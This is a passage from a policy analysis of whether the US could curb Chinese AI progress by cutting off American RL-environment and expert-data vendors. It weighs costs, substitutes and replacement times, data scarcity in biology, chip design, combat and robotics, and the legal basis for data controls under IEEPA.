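where p is the price of a task, c is the compute spent on it and d is the share of tasks that are faulty. Take c as $2,400. If half of a batch of $200 tasks are faulty, each sound one costs $5,200. If only 5% of a batch of $2,000 tasks are faulty, each sound one costs about $4,600. On these numbers the cheap batch is the better buy only if fewer than about 44% of its tasks are faulty. A lab that tests tasks before training on them can lower that cost, but someone has to do the testing, and good supervisors are hard to find.

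### What American vendors sell to Chinese labs

Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend $500 million a year with American vendors, a figure Dagher also uses. According to the AI newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the business, who passed on estimates of the market's size from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labelling of every kind, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments.

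The known sales of individual vendors fall well short of that total. According to Roko's Basilisk, AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, and Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. Zhou puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, so a 2% share would be about $25 million a year. In December Mercor's chief executive put the Chinese share below 1%, according to *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Kulikova's Russian summary of a later Forbes article. AfterQuery and Mercor therefore account for at most about 15% of the $500 million, unless AfterQuery's sales are far above the reported minimum. Surge, Turing and smaller vendors would have to earn the other $425 million from Chinese customers. Surge is large enough, with revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, but Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments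 and RL for Science*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, think that vendors' revenue comes mostly from Western labs. The true total may therefore be well below $500 million.

The evidence that this trade exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. In November ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. ChinaTalk cautioned that its evidence varied by company, and the list doesn't show that all nine sold environments. Its most specific finding, based on data it had reviewed, is that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had separately described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee about purchases, without saying what Alibaba bought. Mercor's chief executive also confirms that the company has Chinese clients, so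 this part of the account is fairly secure.

The claim that Surge's environments did a lot for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 has much less support. Kourabi and Patel, who made the claim, wrote only that they "think" Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai and "believe" the environments mattered. A data supplier seemed to contradict them, telling Guixingren that Moonshot rarely buys from outside. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot bought environments in 2025 and has since built its own, or if the supplier knows only about purchases within China.

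Mercor expects the business to grow. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese AI developers as customers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A company would be unlikely to open an office for 1% or 2% of its revenue. Demand is also broadening. Tencent prepared a request for training data that covered finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves, according to Roko's Basilisk. ChinaTalk warned that some environments could have military or criminal uses, but did not establish that any vendor had sold Chinese labs material on cybersecurity or biology.

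### What 1,928 tasks did for a Chinese model

Mercor has published the best measurement of how much this kind of data improves a model. In a guide dated 1 September 2026, it describes training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B further on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. Mercor then tested the model on 480 separate tasks, and the share it solved on a single attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Chance alone would rarely move a result on 480 tasks by more than five percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain this gain.

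At Barber and Denain's prices, 1,928 tasks would cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million. Compute at $2,400 a task would add about $4.6 million, for a total of $5 million to $8.5 million, not counting the simulated software. Any large Chinese lab could afford that.

The labour is also manageable. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and Zhou quotes a Mercor advertisement offering $70 to $80 an hour to lawyers who have practised in China for at least two years. If contractors received two thirds of the price of the 1,928 tasks and earned $75 an hour, they worked about 3,400 to 34,000 hours, which would take a team of 100 specialists one to nine weeks. As the advertisement suggests, some of the experts American vendors hire are Chinese, and Chinese labs can hire them too.

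The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the labour needed to replace all American vendors. If two thirds of $500 million goes to experts at $75 an hour, it pays for about 4.4 million hours, or a year's work for around 2,500 full-time people. At a quarter of that wage, it would pay for about 10,000 people. China has many times that number of lawyers, accountants and programmers. However, recruiting them is easier than checking their work, and labour costs are a poor guide to how long a lab would need to learn to check it.

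Mercor's test has two weaknesses. Mercor sells such tasks, so it had a reason to publish a good result. More importantly, it compared the trained model only with the untrained one, and not with a copy of Qwen trained on 1,928 tasks from a Chinese vendor, GitHub or a language model. The test therefore doesn't show whether almost any competent set of tasks would have produced most of the gain or whether Mercor's reviewers were necessary. A ban on American sales would do lasting damage only if they were necessary.

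The cost of compute also limits how much data a lab can use. If Chinese labs spent all $500 million on tasks at $2,000 each, they would get 250,000 tasks and need about $600 million of compute to train on them. At $200 each, they would get 2.5 million tasks and need $6 billion. These labs are short of chips, so a large part of the $500 million probably pays for other work, such as demonstrations and ratings. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to prefer examples for fine-tuning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team spent only about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. As that share rises, Chinese labs will need both more environments and more chips.

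### What Chinese labs can build themselves

Coding environments are the easiest to replace. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that automatically turns public code into tasks. It starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 GitHub projects. For each promising change, a language model works out how to install the software, and a program runs the project's tests before and after the change. The pipeline keeps the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards, and no passing test starts to fail. This leaves 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original changes. A lab that needs more can have a model plant bugs in working code and keep the bugs that make a test fail.

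DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many tasks at the vendors' prices would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

Even if a lab can make coding tasks this cheaply, it may still want to buy more realistic ones, which is probably why Alibaba apparently paid Mercor. Many GitHub tasks involve a single bug and a set of tests, while customers want models that can follow a discussion among colleagues, update a list of open jobs and change code in several places. Public projects also don't show how a private company works. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups for their private code. According to Guixingren, the Chinese vendor Humanlaya buys the records of bankrupt companies, preferably ones that had around 100 employees at their peak. Vendors use a company's emails, chats and business records to build a simulation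 of its workplace.

For professional work outside coding, the evidence on Chinese labs' abilities is mixed. According to a published summary of Lambert's *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026), Chinese labs differ from Western ones partly in preferring to build RL data rather than buy it. Lambert saw six organisations in 36 hours, including Moonshot and Z.ai, plus Alibaba, so this impression rests mainly on what staff chose to tell a visitor. Another member of the group warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were trying hard to make a good impression. A researcher who wants to look self-reliant has little reason to mention buying data from a US company.

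Guixingren reported in November that Chinese AI labs are both making and buying data. A person familiar with DeepSeek told the outlet that 90% of the lab's researchers work on data, and that groups waiting for chips may label data in the meantime. DeepSeek has also created a job for buying data, MiniMax has begun to set up a purchasing process, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have all increased their outside purchases this year. ByteDance has combined several purchasing and quality-checking teams into one department. Labs that make much of their own data therefore still want more than they can make.

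Barber and Denain heard that American labs are also bringing more of the work in-house to avoid vendors' margins and keep their training priorities secret. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team of experts to rely less on Surge and Mercor. This suggests that labs can learn the vendors' skills, since the vendors' best customers probably wouldn't try to replace them otherwise.

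### China's own data vendors

Investors began to back Chinese vendors heavily in 2026. UniPat, which a former member of Alibaba's Qwen team founded less than a year ago, was reportedly negotiating in September to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba leading the round and Tencent and Sequoia China taking part. UniPat has turned the judgements of medical, financial and legal experts into 3,213 test cases, with an average of about 22 marking criteria each. It has also built a test in which a model carries out 106 jobs using 23 kinds of business software. Copula Lab, whose founders came from MiniMax, is preparing long financial tasks in Chinese.

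Chinese vendors' prices are close to American ones. Guixingren reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of how a user worked through a task, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete workplace task. Kourabi and Patel had expected Chinese vendors to be cheaper than Western ones. If buyers are paying similar prices, either the work is comparable or good suppliers are scarce. Other Chinese reports suggest that good suppliers are scarce.

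Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes the worst of these cases, in which a leading Beijing lab ordered 100,000 legal, medical and coding questions for 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan each. Each contractor kept a share of the money and passed the work on.

| Who did the work | Payment per item |
|---|---|
| Main contractor | 50 yuan |
| Regional subcontractor | 30 yuan |
| Campus agents and organisers of part-time workers | 12 to 15 yuan |
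| Students who wrote the answers | 1.5 to 3 yuan |

The students received between 3% and 6% of what the lab paid. The lab could inspect only 3% to 5% of the items, so the contractors polished the first 5% and used scripts to fill in the rest. The order was for written questions and answers, which are much simpler than an environment. A supplier that can't deliver those is unlikely to build a convincing environment such as a simulated bank.

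Z Finance also found companies that sell labs reasoning copied from stronger models as expert data. They collect long worked solutions from open models, or from foreign closed models through many accounts, and tidy the format. So if American companies succeed in blocking distillation, part of China's domestic data supply would shrink too. Z Finance blames distillation for the industry's weakness because, for two years, labs could get most of the way to the frontier by training on other models' outputs, so few paid for networks of experts or careful marking guides.

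Large labs now test a supplier's data by training a model with and without it, and they blacklist the supplier if the data doesn't help. The industry had lacked this kind of quality control, although Z Finance notes that the same batch may be useful to one lab and not to another.

Z Finance estimates that China's core budget for high-end data is 1 to 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. That is hard to reconcile with $500 million going to American companies alone. Both figures could be right if much of the $500 million pays for ordinary labelling, or if Z Finance's estimate covers only domestic purchases. If the estimate covers all purchases of high-end data, a ban would stop at most three fifths of the $500 million trade.

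The Chinese government is also trying to increase the supply. In June 2026 the National Data Administration announced a plan to create high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields and share them internationally, according to Forward Future, an AI newsletter. Official datasets could give labs facts and documents for building tasks, but labs would still need people to write the tasks, check the graders and find out where models cheat. State funding is better suited to collecting records than to that work, which takes trial and error.

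### How long a cut-off would hurt

A ban wouldn't take away the data Chinese labs already have. Kourabi and Patel write that labs buy a copy of a website once and reuse it to train later models, and that they feed records of old attempts at tasks back into later training. The ban would begin to hurt Chinese labs as their models mastered the existing tasks and needed harder ones.

American labs have already replaced a large data vendor quickly. Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024 and worked for all the major labs. After Meta bought a stake in Scale in 2025, several labs mostly stopped using it. Other vendors filled the gap, and there was no obvious pause in the labs' progress. Chinese labs would find this harder, because the American labs could turn to Surge and Mercor, which already had experience and, in some cases, the same customers, while Chinese labs would be turning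 to younger companies.

Guixingren puts China's data industry six to twelve months behind America's. That is a reasonable starting point for estimating the delay, though the delay would differ by type of data. No one has measured replacement times, so the estimates below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Data | Main substitutes | Likely time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes and similar coding tasks | Automatic pipelines on public code | Weeks, and less for labs that already have one |
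| Copies of websites and office software | Programmers using AI coding tools | A few months |
| Expert-graded work in Chinese | Domestic experts and vendors | Six to twelve months |
| Expert-graded work for foreign markets, such as US law | Experts and vendors outside China | A year or more |

Copying software should get quicker as coding models improve, but one researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people already use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. The last row matters most to labs that want to sell to American or European companies. They could hire foreign experts directly or buy from vendors in other countries. One such vendor is the Australian company Appen, Palazzolo reported in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* (The Information).

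Chinese vendors might need to do more than match what American vendors offer today, because the American vendors would keep improving in the meantime. Mercor estimates that the leading labs have met only 2% to 5% of their need for data, so most of the work may still be ahead. Mercor has a commercial interest in a low estimate, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a vendor with good reviewers and many customers could stay ahead for years.

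Data theft could shorten the US lead. Thieves took four terabytes of data from Mercor in spring 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes the American advantage in specialised data as rapidly vanishing. A stolen dataset would let a Chinese lab skip the slow work of writing and checking tasks, but the lab would still need new tasks for the next model.

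A complete cut-off from American data vendors would probably set Chinese labs back by between a few months and a year in professional work such as finance, law and office tasks, and by much less in coding. Their overall progress would slow by less, because they would continue to improve in other ways. But a lab that lost access to both American vendors and American models would find it harder to recover, since each helps make up for the loss of the other.

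### What would settle it

The most useful test would repeat Mercor's experiment with the missing comparisons. An experimenter would take four copies of the same Qwen model and train one on tasks from an American vendor, one on tasks from a Chinese vendor, and one on tasks from an automatic pipeline, using the same compute for each. The fourth would get no further training, and all four would be scored on tasks that none of the suppliers had written. At Barber and Denain's prices, the three training runs would cost no more than about $25 million. If the copy trained on Chinese tasks gained nearly as much as the one trained on American tasks, a ban would do little more than raise costs for a while.

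Chinese labs probably already know part of the answer, because they test suppliers by comparing models trained with and without each batch of data, but they have no reason to publish it. Outsiders could learn from vendors' contracts how much of the $500 million pays for environments and how much of that work is exclusive. If ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba keep increasing their orders from American vendors while UniPat and its competitors grow, the American vendors are probably selling them something they can't yet buy in China. If Mercor's Asian office opens and wins little Chinese business, domestic suppliers have probably become good enough.

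## In which fields is data still scarce enough to matter?

Most of what data vendors sell comes from experts' knowledge, so a Chinese lab that lost its American vendors could hire other experts. But some data can come only from the physical world. A laboratory has to measure what a mutation does to a protein, a drone has to film a real battlefield, and a person or a robot has to fold a real shirt. Models can generate synthetic versions of this data, but a computer can seldom check whether they are accurate. Money and compute are therefore least likely to make up for missing data in fields like biology, chip design, warfare and robotics.

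### Health records and pathogen data

The United States already denies China some biological data. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps records of people's genes and illnesses in repositories that scientists must apply to use. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela have had no access to these repositories since 4 April 2025. NIH tied the ban to the Data Security Program. The ban covers 21 databases and halts joint projects that use them, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (2025). Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that one is a cancer database that scientists in China used heavily. In September 2025 NIH added security rules for human tissue and other samples,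 and in December it proposed writing the ban into its general policy on sharing genomic data.

Twenty months after the US ban on access to biomedical data began, nobody appears to have shown that it has made any Chinese AI model worse. The geneticists and cancer researchers in Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Int'l Cooperation Projects* expected the ban to damage international research projects, which is different from weakening AI models.

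China has its own health records. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, one company told Graylin that it had free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, covering more than 4,000 types of test. In Graylin and colleagues' report, he calls China's advantage in health data structural and "beyond the reach of export controls". But the records are less useful than one would expect from their number. Ran Guo, who wrote another part of the report, found that Chinese organisations store data in incompatible formats and hesitate to put their most valuable records into shared systems. One of the conference's showpieces, a model that predicts serious heart problems, came from a study of 150,000 people. Given one person who later had such a problem and one who didn't, it assigns the first a higher risk score about 78% of the time. That makes it a useful medical tool, but the study covered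 only a tiny fraction of 300 million patients. Still, China has plenty of patients, and Washington can withhold only American records.

The evidence that missing data limits a model is much stronger for data on viruses. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained the same protein models with and without viral proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn by guessing hidden amino acids in the chain, much as a language model learns by guessing the next word. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. Those trained without viral proteins did worse on viral proteins and about as well on everything else.

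Models trained on complete data improved faster with size than models missing some proteins, so the gap between them widened as they grew. Extra compute did not make up for the missing data, and it helped more when the data was complete. Later training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, so a lab falls behind only for as long as it can't get the data.

Evo 2 provides similar evidence on a much larger scale. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports that they came from more than 128,000 genomes. The developers left out viruses that infect humans, and when users asked for such sequences the model produced random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. Nobody trained a matching version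 of Evo 2 with those viruses included, so its failure is weaker evidence than the results from the paired protein models.

Some scientists want to turn this dependence into a safeguard. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels. The vast majority would fall in the lowest level and stay open. Rules would tighten at each higher level, and scientists would work with the most sensitive data inside a secure computer system that releases approved results but not the records. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield and others, 2026), published in *Science*, urges governments and research funders to adopt limits of this kind. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on such data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts their caution with the White House's Genesis Mission,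 which aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets.

These limits would do little to hold back China in particular. They are meant to prevent misuse by anyone, and they apply to newly created data, since scientists have already published a great deal of older data. China also has laboratories that can produce its own. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the same abilities from ordinary sequence data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

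### Chip designs and factory measurements

Engineers use hardware languages such as Verilog to describe what a circuit should do. There is much less public hardware code than ordinary public software, because companies keep their chip designs as trade secrets. Manufacturers guard their process data even more closely. A chip factory gives its customers a kit of design rules and measurements under a confidentiality agreement, and the kits that anyone can download are for processes many generations old.

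In 2023, Nvidia's ChipNeMo project took Meta's open Llama 2 models and continued their training on Nvidia's private design documents and code. The largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the strongest general models, at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design software, and roughly matched it at summarising bug reports. The tasks came from Nvidia's own engineering work, so the experiment shows that a chip company gains from training on its own records, but not that a Chinese model without Nvidia's code would design worse chips.

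Hardware code is easier to replace than manufacturing data. A simulator can test whether a circuit does what its specification requires, so a lab can generate designs and keep the ones that pass, as labs already do with software. But a simulator can't supply measurements from a factory process that its owner keeps secret or that doesn't exist yet. SMIC, for example, has no EUV machines, so it can't collect data on printing chips with them.

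The United States, through companies like Nvidia, and Taiwan, through TSMC, are better supplied with chip design and manufacturing data than China, although Huawei has years of its own designs and SMIC has records from its older machines. Companies already withhold this data from competitors without a government order. A new data control would therefore add little to the existing controls on chipmaking equipment, except perhaps heavier penalties for theft.

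### Combat data

In March 2026 Ukraine became the first country to open its battlefield data to allies that want to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Ukraine has millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that the collection grows by terabytes a day.

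Drone makers want this footage because most failed missions are lost when the enemy jams the radio link between pilot and drone. A drone that can recognise and follow a target by itself doesn't need the link, but its software has to be trained on footage of real vehicles and soldiers trying to escape. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that success rates are rising quickly as drones gain specialised vision models, though better aircraft, pilots and tactics may explain some of the improvement. No one seems to have published a direct test, which would compare the same software trained with and without Ukrainian footage.

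Ukraine has partly solved the problem that data is easy to copy. Partners can train models on the videos but can't take the videos away. A single centre in the defence ministry controls access and can withdraw it. Old footage also loses value as tactics change, so partners need continued access to stay current. However, they can take the trained models, which retain what they learned from the videos.

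China is probably short of battlefield data, but the shortage is hard to measure. Its last large war was against Vietnam in 1979, long before small drones and digital sensors. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that peacetime exercises and simulations cannot reproduce a live battlefield on Ukraine's scale. But Russia has been filming the same war. If it shared its recordings, China could have much of what Ukraine is withholding, and outsiders might never find out.

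The United States has shortages too. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the chief technology officer of the navy's surface forces said the navy was capturing "minuscule percentages" of that. The country has plenty of combat data, but much of it comes from overhead surveillance and from fighting weaker opponents. Its advantage over China in data on drone warfare therefore depends largely on Ukraine. Ukraine relies too heavily on American support to threaten to cut off the data, but the United States still doesn't control the supply.

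### Robot data

People most often say China is ahead in robotics. A robot that works in a home or a factory has to learn how objects feel, slip and bend, and the web has very few recordings of that. China is setting up centres to make them, with more than 70 "training grounds" open by the end of June and over 40 more planned or under construction, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Robots there pick up bottles and scan parcels while people in motion-capture suits fold laundry. *Humanoid robots aren't ready to take jobs yet* (Reuters, 2026) reports that national and local governments spent at least $230 million on humanoid robots and related equipment in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier.

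China also makes most humanoid robots, with estimates of its share of 2025 shipments ranging from about 80% to 95%. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026), from a German research institute that studies China, reports that Chinese factories installed more industrial robots in the past five years than the rest of the world combined. But most of those are fixed arms that do one job, and an arm that repeats the same weld all day records very little data that would help a robot learn to fold a shirt.

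Counting hours of recordings gives a different picture of who is ahead.

| Source | Hours of recordings |
|---|---|
| Generalist AI, a US company, November 2025 | 270,000, growing by over 10,000 a week |
| Generalist AI, for its next model | 500,000 |
| A training base in Beijing, after less than six months | Nearly 20,000 |
| The whole sector, by an industry estimate from 2026 | About 500,000 of high quality |
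| Needed for robots with general physical skills, by the same estimate | 100 million |

Generalist AI's figures come from its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and *GEN-1*, the Beijing figure from Yicai's *Over 100 Androids Train for Precision Tasks*, and the industry estimate from an analyst quoted by Reuters. Generalist AI, a single American company, reports as much data as the analyst estimates for the entire sector. The company and the analyst probably use different standards for what counts.

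The Beijing base collected roughly 800 hours of data a week, less than a tenth of the rate Generalist AI reported in November 2025. If all 70 centres matched the Beijing base, China would collect about 56,000 hours a week, more than five times Generalist AI's rate. Even then, reaching 100 million hours would take about 34 years.

The centres' output is also uneven. At one in Liuzhou, in southern China, Reuters reported that an experienced trainer needs 50 attempts to get one usable movement, and a novice needs 300. Staff there said the project had no clear path to profit. Robots from different makers have different joints and sensors, so a recording from one is often hard to reuse on another. A Chinese industry standard for the quality of these datasets was due to take effect on 1 November 2026, but it can't make old recordings work on new robots.

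Recording people instead of robots could make training data cheaper to collect. Chinese companies now recruit people to record their own hand movements with a portable device for about 20 yuan (about $3) an hour, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*. At that wage, 100 million hours would cost 2 billion yuan, or roughly $290 million, and would take 50,000 people working for a year. This estimate leaves out equipment, checking and wasted takes, and it assumes that a recording of a hand is worth as much as a recording of a robot, which is doubtful. China can afford 70 training grounds, so it can also afford to test that assumption.

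More data does seem to produce better robots. Generalist AI trained versions of its model on different amounts of data, gave each version the same further training on particular jobs, and measured how badly it predicted the next movement. The error followed

L = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error, D is the number of recorded actions, and D_c and α are constants for each job. The value of α decides how expensive progress is. If it is 0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as much data, and if it is 0.1, about a thousand times as much. Only the larger models kept improving. One with a billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from extra data, while those with six and seven billion went on learning. These are a company's results about its own product, but the pattern resembles the one in the protein experiment, where data and compute each made the other more valuable.

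Generalist AI also found that the variety and quality of recordings matter more than the number of hours, which puts halls where rows of robots repeat the same motions at a disadvantage. The company collects data in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces around the world. Some Chinese companies are moving toward this approach, such as X Square Robot, which trains on data from 100 households.

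China's lead in robots therefore hasn't given it a lead in robot capabilities. The Standard cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of the 23,000 humanoids China shipped in the first half of 2026 can do practical work on a production line, largely for lack of good data. MERICS and Graylin both see software as the weak point. Chinese robot makers depend on Nvidia for chips, simulators and training tools, and Graylin thinks this layer is the most exposed to limits on compute.

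At present, a restriction on robot data would probably hurt neither the United States nor China much. If Beijing barred exports of recordings from its training grounds, the American company with the largest known collection would lose little, since it runs its own collection network. If Washington barred exports of American recordings, Chinese companies could pay people to make more. Beijing would have more leverage if it restricted hardware. Almost all the teams at this year's RoboCup, an international robot football contest, used Chinese machines, according to a manager at a South Korean robot maker. In July the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, which protects American industry but deprives American researchers of the cheapest way to collect robot data.

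The balance could shift within a few years. A robot that does paid work records its own successes and failures, so a country with a million working robots would get training data almost free. If Chinese humanoids become useful enough for factories to keep them running, the number of them will start to matter, and a restriction on data could then work against the United States. Washington would also have military reasons to worry. Baptista, who reviewed more than 100 Chinese military documents for Reuters, found that the armed forces are testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and that the research covers training data.

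### From a narrow system to a frontier model

The table shows how the four fields rate on the five tests for a chokepoint, with China as the rival. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Test | Biology | Chip design | Military | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Strong for models of viruses | Strong for work on a company's own chips | Likely for drones, but unmeasured | Strong |
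| Few suppliers | No | Yes, in several countries | Yes, mainly Ukraine and Russia | No |
| Denial | New data and patient records only | Yes, and owners already do it | Yes, while Ukraine keeps the videos | Difficult |
| Detection | Poor | Poor | Good at Ukraine's data centre, poor elsewhere | Poor |
| Slow replacement | Slow for some experiments | Years for factory data | Very slow without a war | Years, for every country |

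Combat data comes closest to passing all five tests, and factory data is next. Neither is an input to the models that started the argument in Washington. Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier without Ukrainian drone footage, and Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that American frontier models also learned largely from the open internet. Armed forces increasingly use such models to help choose targets, and a lack of combat data may make the models worse at this, but it hasn't kept them from the frontier.

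The experiments with filtered data support the same distinction. Besides reporting their own results on proteins, Maiwald and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers removed one subject from the training data of general language models. The models became worse at that subject but stayed about as good at the others.

General ability carries over to narrow tasks more readily than narrow skills carry over to general ability. Many robot models start from a general model that already understands images and text, and Anthropic found that better reasoning helps in biology too. A rival with a strong general model therefore has a head start in each field even without the field's data, and lacking that data does little harm to its general model.

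This evidence may understate the effect of missing data. The general models in the filtering studies had at most about 7 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K3's size, and the protein experiment shows that the effect can grow with model size. Researchers have also mostly removed one subject at a time. A lab shut out of twenty fields at once might end up with a model that is noticeably worse at the mixed work customers pay for, even if no single loss mattered.

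A larger version of the protein experiment could show whether field data matters to a frontier model. Researchers would train pairs of general models at several sizes, using the same compute and number of tokens for both models in a pair. One model would get private data from, say, chip factories and hospitals, and the other would get ordinary text instead. Researchers would then test both on unrelated subjects, such as law or ordinary software repair. If the first model did better on those subjects, and its lead widened with size, field data would be an input to frontier AI, and a government would have reason to control it as such. If the lead stayed within chips and medicine, the case for controls would have to rest on the danger of those narrow abilities.

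Chip design data could also affect frontier models indirectly. Suppose a narrow model trained on private designs helped Huawei finish a better chip a year early. Every Chinese lab would then have more compute, even if none of them had seen the data. Benchmarks can't measure that effect, so the evidence would have to come from inside a chip company, by comparing the speed and chip performance of similar design teams with and without such a model.

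## Could data controls be enforced, and how do they compare with chip controls?

The United States bars Chinese institutions from some of its genetic databases, but it has no comparable rule for the environments and expert demonstrations that data vendors make for AI labs. Dagher thinks the president could create one without waiting for Congress, by extending the rule that limits sales of personal data.

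### From emergency powers to the Data Security Program

The legal authority for data controls starts with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once a president declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the act lets the government forbid or regulate business with foreigners. A company that breaks the resulting rules can be fined up to twice the value of the deal, and people who break them deliberately can go to prison.

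In February 2024 President Biden used these powers to sign Executive Order 14117, which declared it a national security threat for China and other "countries of concern" to acquire Americans' personal data in bulk. Dagher points out that the order already warns that such data can "fuel the creation and refinement of artificial intelligence". The Justice Department then wrote the detailed rules, called the Data Security Program (28 CFR Part 202), which took effect in April 2025.

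The program covers genomes and other biological data, biometric identifiers, precise locations, health and financial records, and combinations of identifiers such as a name and a device number. An American company may not sell a Chinese buyer such data on more than a set number of Americans, which ranges from 100 for genomes to 100,000 for combinations of identifiers. A company counts as Chinese if Chinese owners hold at least half of it, wherever its offices are.

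Section 202.249 excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets. The program therefore doesn't cover a simulated bank with invented customers or a marking guide for legal memos. Even the emails of a bankrupt company, which vendors buy to make their simulations realistic, would rarely identify 100,000 people.

### Dagher's extension

Dagher wants the president to issue a new order treating sales of AI development services to China and similar countries as a national emergency. The Justice Department would then write a second rule modeled on the first. The rule would list the covered services, from experts' written-out reasoning to RL environments, and the covered Chinese developers, and officials would keep both lists up to date.

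Vendors could not sell any of these services to a listed developer. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to check the customer's ownership and which models the data is meant for. A vendor that overlooked clear warning signs could be punished for the sale. Environments and datasets that anyone can download would be exempt.

A Chinese lab can set up a new company faster than officials can add its name to a list of developers. The Justice Department's existing program avoids this problem with an ownership test. If the department kept that test and used the list only to name the most important developers, a new subsidiary would be off limits from its first day. Commerce's blacklist currently lacks such a test because BIS has suspended its rule on majority-owned affiliates.

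The exemption for public data leaves a smaller gap. A Chinese lab could pay an American group to build a dataset and publish it, but the lab's competitors would get the data at the same time. A carefully drafted rule could also treat the payment as a covered service.

### Would the courts allow it?

The Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988, bars the president from using the act to directly or indirectly restrict trade in informational materials such as books, films and recordings. A vendor could argue that a dataset is informational material. Dagher proposes avoiding the amendment by regulating data as a service designed to a customer's specification, and says the current program relies on the same idea.

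The Treasury Department, which runs sanctions under IEEPA, has long made a similar distinction. It reads the amendment as protecting works that already exist but not works that an American makes to order for a sanctioned customer.

The TikTok cases are less encouraging for Dagher. In 2020 the Trump administration used IEEPA to forbid American companies from doing business with the app, arguing that it was regulating commercial deals, not videos. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, largely because of the Berman Amendment, since cutting off the app would also have cut off its users' videos. A vendor that works privately for one lab is very different from millions of people publishing videos, but a judge might well see a finished environment in a vendor's catalogue as closer to a film than to a service.

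Vendors could also appeal to the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that limited the sale of pharmacy records, treating the trade in such data largely as speech. In January 2025 it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, citing the personal data China might collect. The TikTok ruling suggests that a narrow rule with a solid security rationale could survive. The TikTok law was also an act of Congress, which the Berman Amendment doesn't limit, so legislation would be safer than Dagher's executive order, though slower.

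Dagher's proposal therefore stands on its firmest legal ground with custom orders, which are also the sales that a leaked copy can't replace.

Export control law is another way to restrict these sales, and it may already cover some of them. Hovde thinks much of the vendors' foreign business is outside BIS's authority, but that their software tools could fall within it and some datasets may come to contain controlled know-how as models advance. RL environments are software, and BIS blacklisted Z.ai in January 2025, so an American vendor probably needs a licence to send Z.ai an environment that isn't public. The rules mostly don't cover services, such as hourly work rating answers. Blacklisting more labs would restrict part of the trade without any new rule on data.

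### Where a ban would leak

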